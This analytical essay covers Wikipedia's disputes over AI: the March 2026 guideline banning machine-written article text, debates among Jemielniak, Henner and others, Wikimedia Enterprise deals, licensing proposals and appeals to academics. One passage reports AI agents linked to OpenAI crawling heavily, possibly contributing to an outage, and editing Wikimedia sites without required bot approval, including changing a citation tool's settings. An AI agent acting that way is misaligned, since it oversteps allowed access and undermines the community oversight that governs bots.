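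Media Viewer, which opens pictures in an overlay over the article, led to a much worse quarrel. In August 2014 German-language editors voted to turn it off by default, and one of their administrators changed the site's code to do so. The Foundation undid the change and created a new level of page protection, "superprotect", which stopped administrators from editing that code. It lifted the protection within weeks and abolished the new level in November 2015, a few months after Jemielniak joined the board. The Foundation also improved Media Viewer's design and made it easier to turn off, but left it on by default, which the German editors had voted against.

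The Foundation's board wanted the image filter to let readers hide sexual or violent pictures from themselves. It held a referendum in August 2011, and more than 20,000 people took part. Voters could say how important the feature was but had no plain way to vote against it. Opponents argued that someone would have to decide which images counted as offensive, which is hard to do neutrally, and that outside censors could reuse the labels. German-language editors held their own poll and rejected the filter by a large majority. The board dropped the plan in July 2012, and the filter was never built.

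So only VisualEditor clearly supports his reading. That dispute could end in compromise because people objected mainly to faults that programmers could fix. People objected to the filter on principle, so fixing it would not have satisfied them. Opponents of the summaries made both kinds of objection. If inaccuracy is the main problem, a better model and an approval step might persuade many of them. Those who don't want any machine-written text on Wikipedia would still refuse, and English Wikipedia has moved towards their position since June 2025.

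### The March 2026 guideline

For years editors could not agree on a general rule about language models. In 2023 many considered a ban too harsh, because the tools saved some people time, and a proposed policy never passed. According to Bjork-James (2026), in *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence*, supporters of AI kept warning of a ban on grammar checkers, while opponents could not agree on a minimum list of forbidden uses. Editors instead passed a series of narrow rules. By January 2026 English Wikipedia told people not to generate new articles from scratch, and let editors strike out obviously machine-written comments in discussions. Administrators could delete a new page without debate if it contained signs that its author had not read it, such as references to works that don't exist.

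In March 2026 editors adopted a much broader guideline, which prohibits AI-generated text in articles. Its two exceptions, according to Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues in *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints*, let editors use a model to copy-edit their own writing and to help translate an article from another language's Wikipedia into English. InternetUA's *Нема довіри. Вікіпедія не дозволить штучному інтелекту редагувати статті* (2026) adds that editors may not use the copy-editing exception to insert passages the model has written. The stated reason for the ban is that generated text often breaks Wikipedia's core policies, such as those on verifiability and original research. Chaotic Enby, the editor who proposed it, told 404 Media that "the mood was shifting", and that people who had been cautiously optimistic were now worried.

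Both exceptions start from something a person wrote, so an editor can compare the result with the original. An editor can check a summary against its article in the same way, so Femke's proposal is closer to the spirit of the guideline than it looks. But the guideline's wording excludes it, because a summary is new text.

Jemielniak published his criticism two months before the guideline, and he could treat the guideline as confirmation. But it also complicates his argument, because a community that could no longer change would have stayed deadlocked, and this one passed several new rules in about a year, all of them restrictive. The rules are hard to enforce. Invented references expose only people who paste without reading, and someone who tidies up a model's draft leaves little trace. Since September 2026, VisualEditor has shown a warning to people on English Wikipedia who paste in text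 carrying a chatbot's hidden metadata, but this too catches mainly careless users.

### Henner, the replies and Wales

Christophe Henner, the former board chair, was harsher than Jemielniak. In his January 2026 essay, Henner called the hostility to AI in parts of the community "strategic malpractice" and compared it to schools' past bans on Wikipedia. He thinks AI is only speeding up a decline that began earlier. New registrations across the Wikimedia projects fell from 317,000 a month in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025. He also thinks Wikipedia's real product is its process for checking claims, and that the Foundation should sell AI companies services built on it, such as confidence ratings for individual facts. *Is time running out for Wikipedia?* (2026), a newsletter from the consultancy Beutler Ink, called Jemielniak's article the more measured of the two.

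They differ most on who should decide. Henner wants the Foundation to stop waiting for consensus, work out a plan in private with a small group, and only then open it to debate, all within six months. The Foundation came close to governing without consent in 2014, then gave up the power it had created to do so. Henner allows two years for the whole change and admits the figure is a gut feeling.

Many of the replies were about Henner's use of Anthropic's model Claude to help write the essay. One editor could not get past the irony of using AI to write a warning about a world flooded with AI text. Another editor, Rhododendrites, responded to the essay's argument and conceded that the community sometimes rejects promising experiments on principle. But companies with far more money are already building AI products, and copying them might only make Wikipedia easier to replace. Staying "human-to-a-fault"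 could be a sensible strategy if people come to value text written by other people, though nobody has evidence yet on whether they will.

Jimmy Wales stands between the two camps. He told the news agency AFP in June 2026 that invented facts were less common in newer models but still "very, very bad", as Kitson (2026) reports in *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*. He would not let AI edit articles directly. According to InternetUA, he suggested it could alert editors to news on niche subjects that they would otherwise miss. Some evidence suggests that a similar division of labour works. Bjork-James describes a trial in which the editor Tilman Bayer had GPT-5 look for mistakes in the article featured on Wikipedia's front page each day. Over a month it suggested 56, and Bayer confirmed 38. People had missed these errors even though the featured articles are among the encyclopedia's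 best. But Bayer did not confirm nearly a third of the suggestions, so it would have been unwise to let the model make the corrections itself.

Software that learns from examples already edits Wikipedia. ClueBot NG has used a neural network to find and undo vandalism since 2010, and editors accepted it long ago. At the Wikimania conference in July 2026, Chris Albon, who runs machine learning at the Foundation, described a newer tool that works in a similar way, according to a transcript published by archive.tw (2026). Each community sets how certain the software must be before it reverts an edit, and Albon recalled that Turkish Wikipedia had chosen 98.5 per cent. A mistaken revert restores earlier text and anyone can undo it, whereas the summaries would have shown readers new claims that no one could undo in the same way. On the same panel, Wales said he expected editors to start running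 AI bots with their community's approval, and warned them not to overlook good uses of the technology out of anger at bad machine-written text.

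## What does he ask of AI companies and academics?

In his January 2026 articles, Jemielniak asks AI companies to credit Wikipedia in their answers and to pay for its content through Wikimedia Enterprise, the Foundation's commercial service, instead of scraping it. More tentatively, he suggests training language models only on Wikimedia material and revising the Creative Commons licences. He wants academics to edit Wikipedia articles and universities to reward them for it. He had been making this appeal for ten years before he added AI to it.

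### Credit in the answers

Attribution is supposed to give chatbot users a way back to the article, where a few of them might edit or donate. The Foundation wants this too. In a statement that Techdirt quotes, it asks companies to show where information comes from and also to "elevate opportunities to visit and participate in those sources".

Wikipedia's licence already requires credit, but only for uses that need permission under copyright law. If a chatbot reproduces a paragraph from an article, its operator needs permission and therefore has to name the source. If the chatbot gives the same facts in other words, it is doubtful that the operator has to give credit, because copyright protects the wording of a text, not the facts in it. A court would have to decide how close the paraphrase came to the original. Developers also copy every article to train a model, but they argue that this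 is fair use, a rule in United States law that allows some copying without permission. If they are right, the licence's conditions don't apply to training.

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer. Their software fetches pages and passes them to the model along with the question, so the operator knows which pages to credit, unlike with facts the model learned in training.

The Foundation's legal position follows this difference. In late October 2026 it submitted a brief in the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, although it is not a party to the case. The newspaper alleges that the companies illegally trained chatbots on millions of its articles, and they reply that this was fair use (Wright 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation Tries to Save Itself From Oblivion*). The Foundation accepts that training is fair use but argues that a chatbot which fetches pages must obey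 their licences (Rijo 2026, *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use*). As of 2 November, the judge had not yet accepted the brief. If the court adopted the Foundation's view, companies would be legally required to give credit in some chatbot answers in the United States, but they would still owe nothing for training on Wikipedia.

It is less clear whether credit would help much. ChatGPT already favours Wikipedia as a source, according to Wikimedia Deutschland's brochure *The Challenge of Generative AI*. But Open Future cites a Pew study in which only 1 per cent of people who saw an AI search summary clicked a link in it. At that rate, links alone would bring back very few readers, and so very few editors.

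Credit can also go to the wrong encyclopedia. Techdirt describes tests by the Guardian in which ChatGPT cited Grokipedia, Elon Musk's AI-generated encyclopedia, on a wide range of subjects. Researchers had found that one group of Grokipedia's articles closely resembles Wikipedia's. A chatbot could therefore name its source correctly and still send the reader to an imitation of Wikipedia that has no volunteer community to join.

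### Paying instead of scraping

Anyone may copy Wikipedia's text for free, so Wikimedia Enterprise charges for delivering it. Customers can request the latest version of a single article, download a whole language edition in a file updated every hour, or receive changes as editors make them, according to Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikipedia 25th Anniversary Enterprise Partners Announcement* (2026). They get current text in a consistent format and have less reason to send bots through millions of pages, which reduces the load on the Foundation's servers.

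The Foundation launched the service in 2021. On 15 January 2026, Wikipedia's birthday, it named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as partners for the first time, alongside Google and several smaller companies. It had reached these agreements over the previous year, so they were not a response to Jemielniak's articles. It did not disclose the prices. Enterprise brought in $8.3 million in the financial year 2024–25, about 4 per cent of the Foundation's revenue, according to Open Future. Google had given more than $10 million in total before it became a customer, but it could have stopped those gifts at any time.

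OpenAI and Anthropic were still not partners in July 2026. The Foundation cannot make them pay for text that its licence lets them copy, so its main leverage is to make scraping harder. The Foundation's engineers said in The Signpost (2025) that they constantly had to block crawlers before these caused problems for readers.

It is hard to tell how well this works. According to Open Future, page views by bots that identify themselves fell from a peak of 5.9 billion in October 2023 to 3.5 billion in March 2026. Blocking and paid access may both have contributed. But traffic from undeclared bots did not peak until September 2025, when it reached 4.5 billion views, so some operators may have stopped declaring their bots.

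AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, create a newer problem. In October 2026 the Foundation said that agents it linked to OpenAI had made millions of automated requests and crawled millions of pages. Most of the traffic went to Wikidata, a database of facts, and Wikimedia Commons, a collection of images and other media, according to InternetUA's *Wikimedia звинуватила AI-агентів OpenAI у мільйонах запитів до своїх платформ* (2026). Business Standard's *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026) reports that this load may have contributed to a partial outage of Wikidata's query service in May.

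The agents also edited Wikimedia sites without the approval that editors require for bots. Most of these edits were tests in areas ordinary readers don't see, but a few changed the settings of a citation tool, possibly to fetch data from other websites through it. A contract with OpenAI might not have prevented any of this, because an agent that finds its own way to information may not use Enterprise, even though it gives the company a better way to get the text.

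### Models built on Wikimedia material

A model trained only on Wikimedia material would be attractive because anyone could inspect its training text, all of which would be freely licensed. The main obstacle is the amount of text. Wikipedia has about 65 million articles across all languages. Even at 500 words each, they would total about 33 billion words, while the developers of leading models use trillions. Many of the articles also cover the same subjects in different languages, and an encyclopedia contains few examples of conversation or of someone working through a problem. Such a model would probably be much weaker than commercial models. It could also still invent facts, because a model can combine what it learned from accurate text into something false.

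Open Future doubts that Wikimedia could build a leading model even without this restriction, because no Wikimedia organisation has the computing power, engineers or money. It proposes in a white paper that Wikimedia join other organisations to build and run public AI systems by 2030. One possible partner is Apertus, a government-funded open model built by two Swiss universities and a supercomputing centre. Wikimedia would supply data and help set the rules, including a requirement that the resulting services send readers back to Wikipedia.

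Wikimedia Deutschland has taken a cheaper route with its Wikidata Embedding Project. The project uses a model to turn Wikidata's more than 119 million entries into vectors, which are lists of numbers that are similar for entries with similar meanings. A chatbot's software can convert a user's question in the same way, find the nearest entries and pass them to whatever language model it uses. The chatbot can then name Wikidata as its source. This gives small developers free access to checked facts without anyone training a new model. But Wikidata stores short statements such as populations and dates of birth, so it cannot replace the explanations in an article.

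### New licences or a wider settlement

Jemielniak is open to revising the Creative Commons licences, which would change the terms on which volunteers share their work. A new version might require AI developers to credit the sources of their training text, or to release models trained on it under similar terms. Open Future also thinks the rules on attribution and share-alike need redesigning for AI.

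Molly White, who writes a technology newsletter, argues against tighter licences in *Wait, not like that*. White thinks no licence can forbid every use an author might dislike and still keep the work free. Restrictions on AI would also affect people the authors want to reach, as do paywalls and tests to exclude bots. White asks whether it matters if a child learns how compound interest works from ChatGPT instead of from Wikipedia's own site.

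For Jemielniak it matters whether people visit Wikipedia, because a child who never visits can never start to edit it. White accepts this point later in the same essay, and warns that AI companies are "destroying their own food supply". They agree about the danger and two of the remedies, attribution and payment through Enterprise, but differ over whether licences should become stricter.

White's argument is stronger, mainly because stricter terms probably wouldn't work. AI companies have already trained on books and articles whose authors reserved all rights. Creative Commons itself holds that copyright law should treat training as non-infringing by default, and the Foundation has now told a court that training is fair use. If American judges agree, no licence condition can restrict training there. If they disagree, the existing licence may already give Wikipedia's editors a claim to attribution.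 A new licence would also come too late for most of the encyclopedia, because companies could keep using the existing text under the old terms.

White would rely on contracts instead, and suggests that volunteers could bargain collectively with AI companies, as unions do with employers. This suggestion is the weakest part of the essay, because if Wikipedia's editors went on strike, companies could keep using everything they had already written, and readers would be hurt first. The Foundation is in a better position to bargain because it controls fast, reliable access to Wikipedia.

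Pranay Khattar and Vasilis Kostakis of Tallinn University of Technology proposed a broader arrangement in *Mining the commons* in March 2026. They worry that paid deals could give a few AI companies influence over Wikipedia, especially if the Foundation negotiates the terms in private. They would treat heavy AI use as a commercial privilege, charge a "commons levy" for it, and reserve some of the money for smaller language editions and community governance. They would also cap the share of Wikimedia's budget that comes from any one client or industry. Governments and international bodies would help pay for Wikipedia as public infrastructure, and philanthropists would fund it steadily instead of project by project.

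The cap is a sensible precaution, but it would change little now, because all of Enterprise's customers together supply about 4 per cent of revenue. The levy is harder, because Khattar and Kostakis want companies to accept it by contract, and OpenAI or Anthropic could decline such a contract just as they could decline Enterprise. Only a government could make the levy compulsory, and Khattar and Kostakis do not say which government would do so or how. They also say the Foundation began to pursue paid deals only after November 2025, when Jimmy Wales publicly told AI companies to pay, but Enterprise was four years old by then.

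### The appeal to academics

In *Bridging the Gap Between Wikipedia and Academia* (2016), Jemielniak and Eduard Aibar, a researcher at the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya, tried to explain why professors distrust Wikipedia. Many think amateurs cannot produce reliable work, associate the site with students who copy from it, or don't know how editors check articles. A former president of the American Library Association had compared professors who recommend Wikipedia to a dietician who prescribes Big Macs. Jemielniak and Aibar thought a threat to academics' status underlay these complaints, since Wikipedia relies on readers to trust a visible process instead of an expert's authority.

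Their best evidence is a survey by Aibar and colleagues of teaching staff at two Spanish universities, with 913 valid responses. Most respondents rated Wikipedia's articles fairly well and used the site often, mainly for subjects outside their own field. Few used it in teaching, and most thought their colleagues had a low opinion of it. Professors who kept quiet about using Wikipedia therefore helped convince each other that using it was disreputable.

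Jemielniak puts more weight on rivalry in *Wikipedia: Why is the common knowledge resource still neglected by academics?*, a 2019 commentary in GigaScience that disclosed his seat on the Foundation's board. He suggests that academics may be hostile mainly because Wikipedia has broken their monopoly on spreading knowledge and reaches far more people than they do. He offers no data for this, and the Spanish survey points to a milder explanation, which is that academics who use Wikipedia every week may still worry about what their colleagues would think.

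To show that Wikipedia is accurate, he first cites a comparison published in Nature in 2005, which found a similar number of errors in Wikipedia and Encyclopaedia Britannica. Britannica disputed the result. The two papers also cite studies in which Wikipedia did well on mental health, anatomy and medicine, though some of the articles were hard to read. Together these make a good case against dismissing the site outright. But Jemielniak and Aibar point out that such studies can check only a tiny fraction of the encyclopedia, usually in one specialised field. Jemielniak also concedes in 2019 that Wikipedia's mistakes differ in kind from those of professional sources, because vandals sometimes replace an article with nonsense. These studies all predate chatbots that can produce a plausible article in seconds, so they cannot show whether editors still catch enough of the errors.

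Jemielniak wants universities to count Wikipedia articles when they decide on tenure, and lecturers to set them as coursework. Students would have to find good sources, combine them and write clearly for readers other than their teacher. He adds that editors would check for plagiarism and comment on the drafts, which saves the lecturer time. But those editors are volunteers who now also have to watch for machine-written text, so a large class handing in chatbot drafts could take up more of their time than its contributions justify.

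Academics in some fields have done this work on a considerable scale. The 2016 paper reports that the Association for Psychological Science had mobilised more than 3,300 scholars and students to edit articles on psychology. In 2019 Jemielniak's main example was the Gene Wiki, a project to bring scientific information about every human gene into Wikipedia. He says it has 10,000 gene pages, which get more than 50 million views a year, an average of about 5,000 each. In medicine, a doctor founded WikiProject Medicine in 2004. *Evolution of Wikipedia's medical content* describes its members as largely health professionals, researchers and students. About 130 people take part in its discussions in any three months, and another 700 edit the articles it covers. Some experts will clearly edit without a reward from their employer, but the size of this group had barely changed since 2013.

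The Nature article of January 2026 makes the same appeal with more urgency. Its opening, which Briefly reproduces, tells academics that "we have systematically failed our greatest knowledge commons". In 2016 Jemielniak and Aibar took Wikipedia's survival for granted and told professors that they would miss out if they didn't join in. Jemielniak now argues that Wikipedia may decline unless they help. He also says that people can do things for it that AI cannot reliably do, such as finding material in archives, writing about neglected subjects and exercising editorial judgement. Archival work is the strongest example, because a model cannot read a document that nobody has scanned. Editorial judgement is a weaker one, since language models already find errors in some of Wikipedia's best articles.

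AI also strengthens his case for having students edit Wikipedia. If chatbots stop people from discovering it as readers, lecturers can still introduce students to it as editors. This would make up for some of the lost visits only if students kept editing after they got their grades, and neither of his earlier papers gives figures on that.

### What the replies add

The blog Science Surf objected that academics stay away from Wikipedia for structural reasons and not out of "mere snobbery". Its post *Academics need to rescue Wikipedia* points out that edits don't count towards tenure, promotion or funding, that anonymous users often undo experts' work, and that Wikipedia's sourcing falls short of academic standards in many fields. Jemielniak had already made the first point in 2019, when he criticised tenure reviews for not counting Wikipedia edits.

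The complaint about reverted edits is more serious, because nothing he asks of universities would solve it. A professor who gets credit for editing still has to persuade strangers who give no weight to academic titles, and Jemielniak's book gives little reason to expect that to change. Tenure credit could even make the disputes worse, because a professor whose promotion depended on an article would have a personal reason to defend every sentence.

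Publishing the same work twice could avoid part of this problem. Jemielniak's 2019 commentary cites a scheme that invites scientists to submit a "topic page" to both PLOS Computational Biology and Wikipedia. The journal version gives the scientist a publication that tenure committees already recognize, and it stays the same even if editors later change the Wikipedia article.

Raffaele Ciriello, a lecturer in information systems at the University of Sydney, sees both poor incentives and elitism as barriers to academics editing Wikipedia. In *Academics should edit Wikipedia*, he asks for training programmes, partnerships with Wikimedia and policies that treat edits as scholarly work. Training would address the problem of academics promoting their own research, which editors dislike. He thinks AI's reliance on Wikipedia doesn't remove the old barriers, but that the threat of AI-driven job cuts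 may finally push universities to value this work. However, universities that are cutting jobs might just as easily drop everything that doesn't bring in money.

Larry Sanger, Wikipedia's co-founder, also called for reform in 2026, but he was responding to a Nature editorial, not to Jemielniak. The editorial, excerpted in Briefly's *Wikipedia is needed now more than ever, 25 years on*, said that Wikipedia had kept its founding values. In *Nature Agreed to Publish My Wikipedia Letter*, Sanger replies that Wikipedia has abandoned neutrality and openness, because its editors dismiss whole publications as unreliable and use a declared consensus to silence dissent while staying anonymous themselves. He does agree that a broad variety of researchers should edit Wikipedia. He says Nature accepted his letter, then rejected it for lack of evidence.
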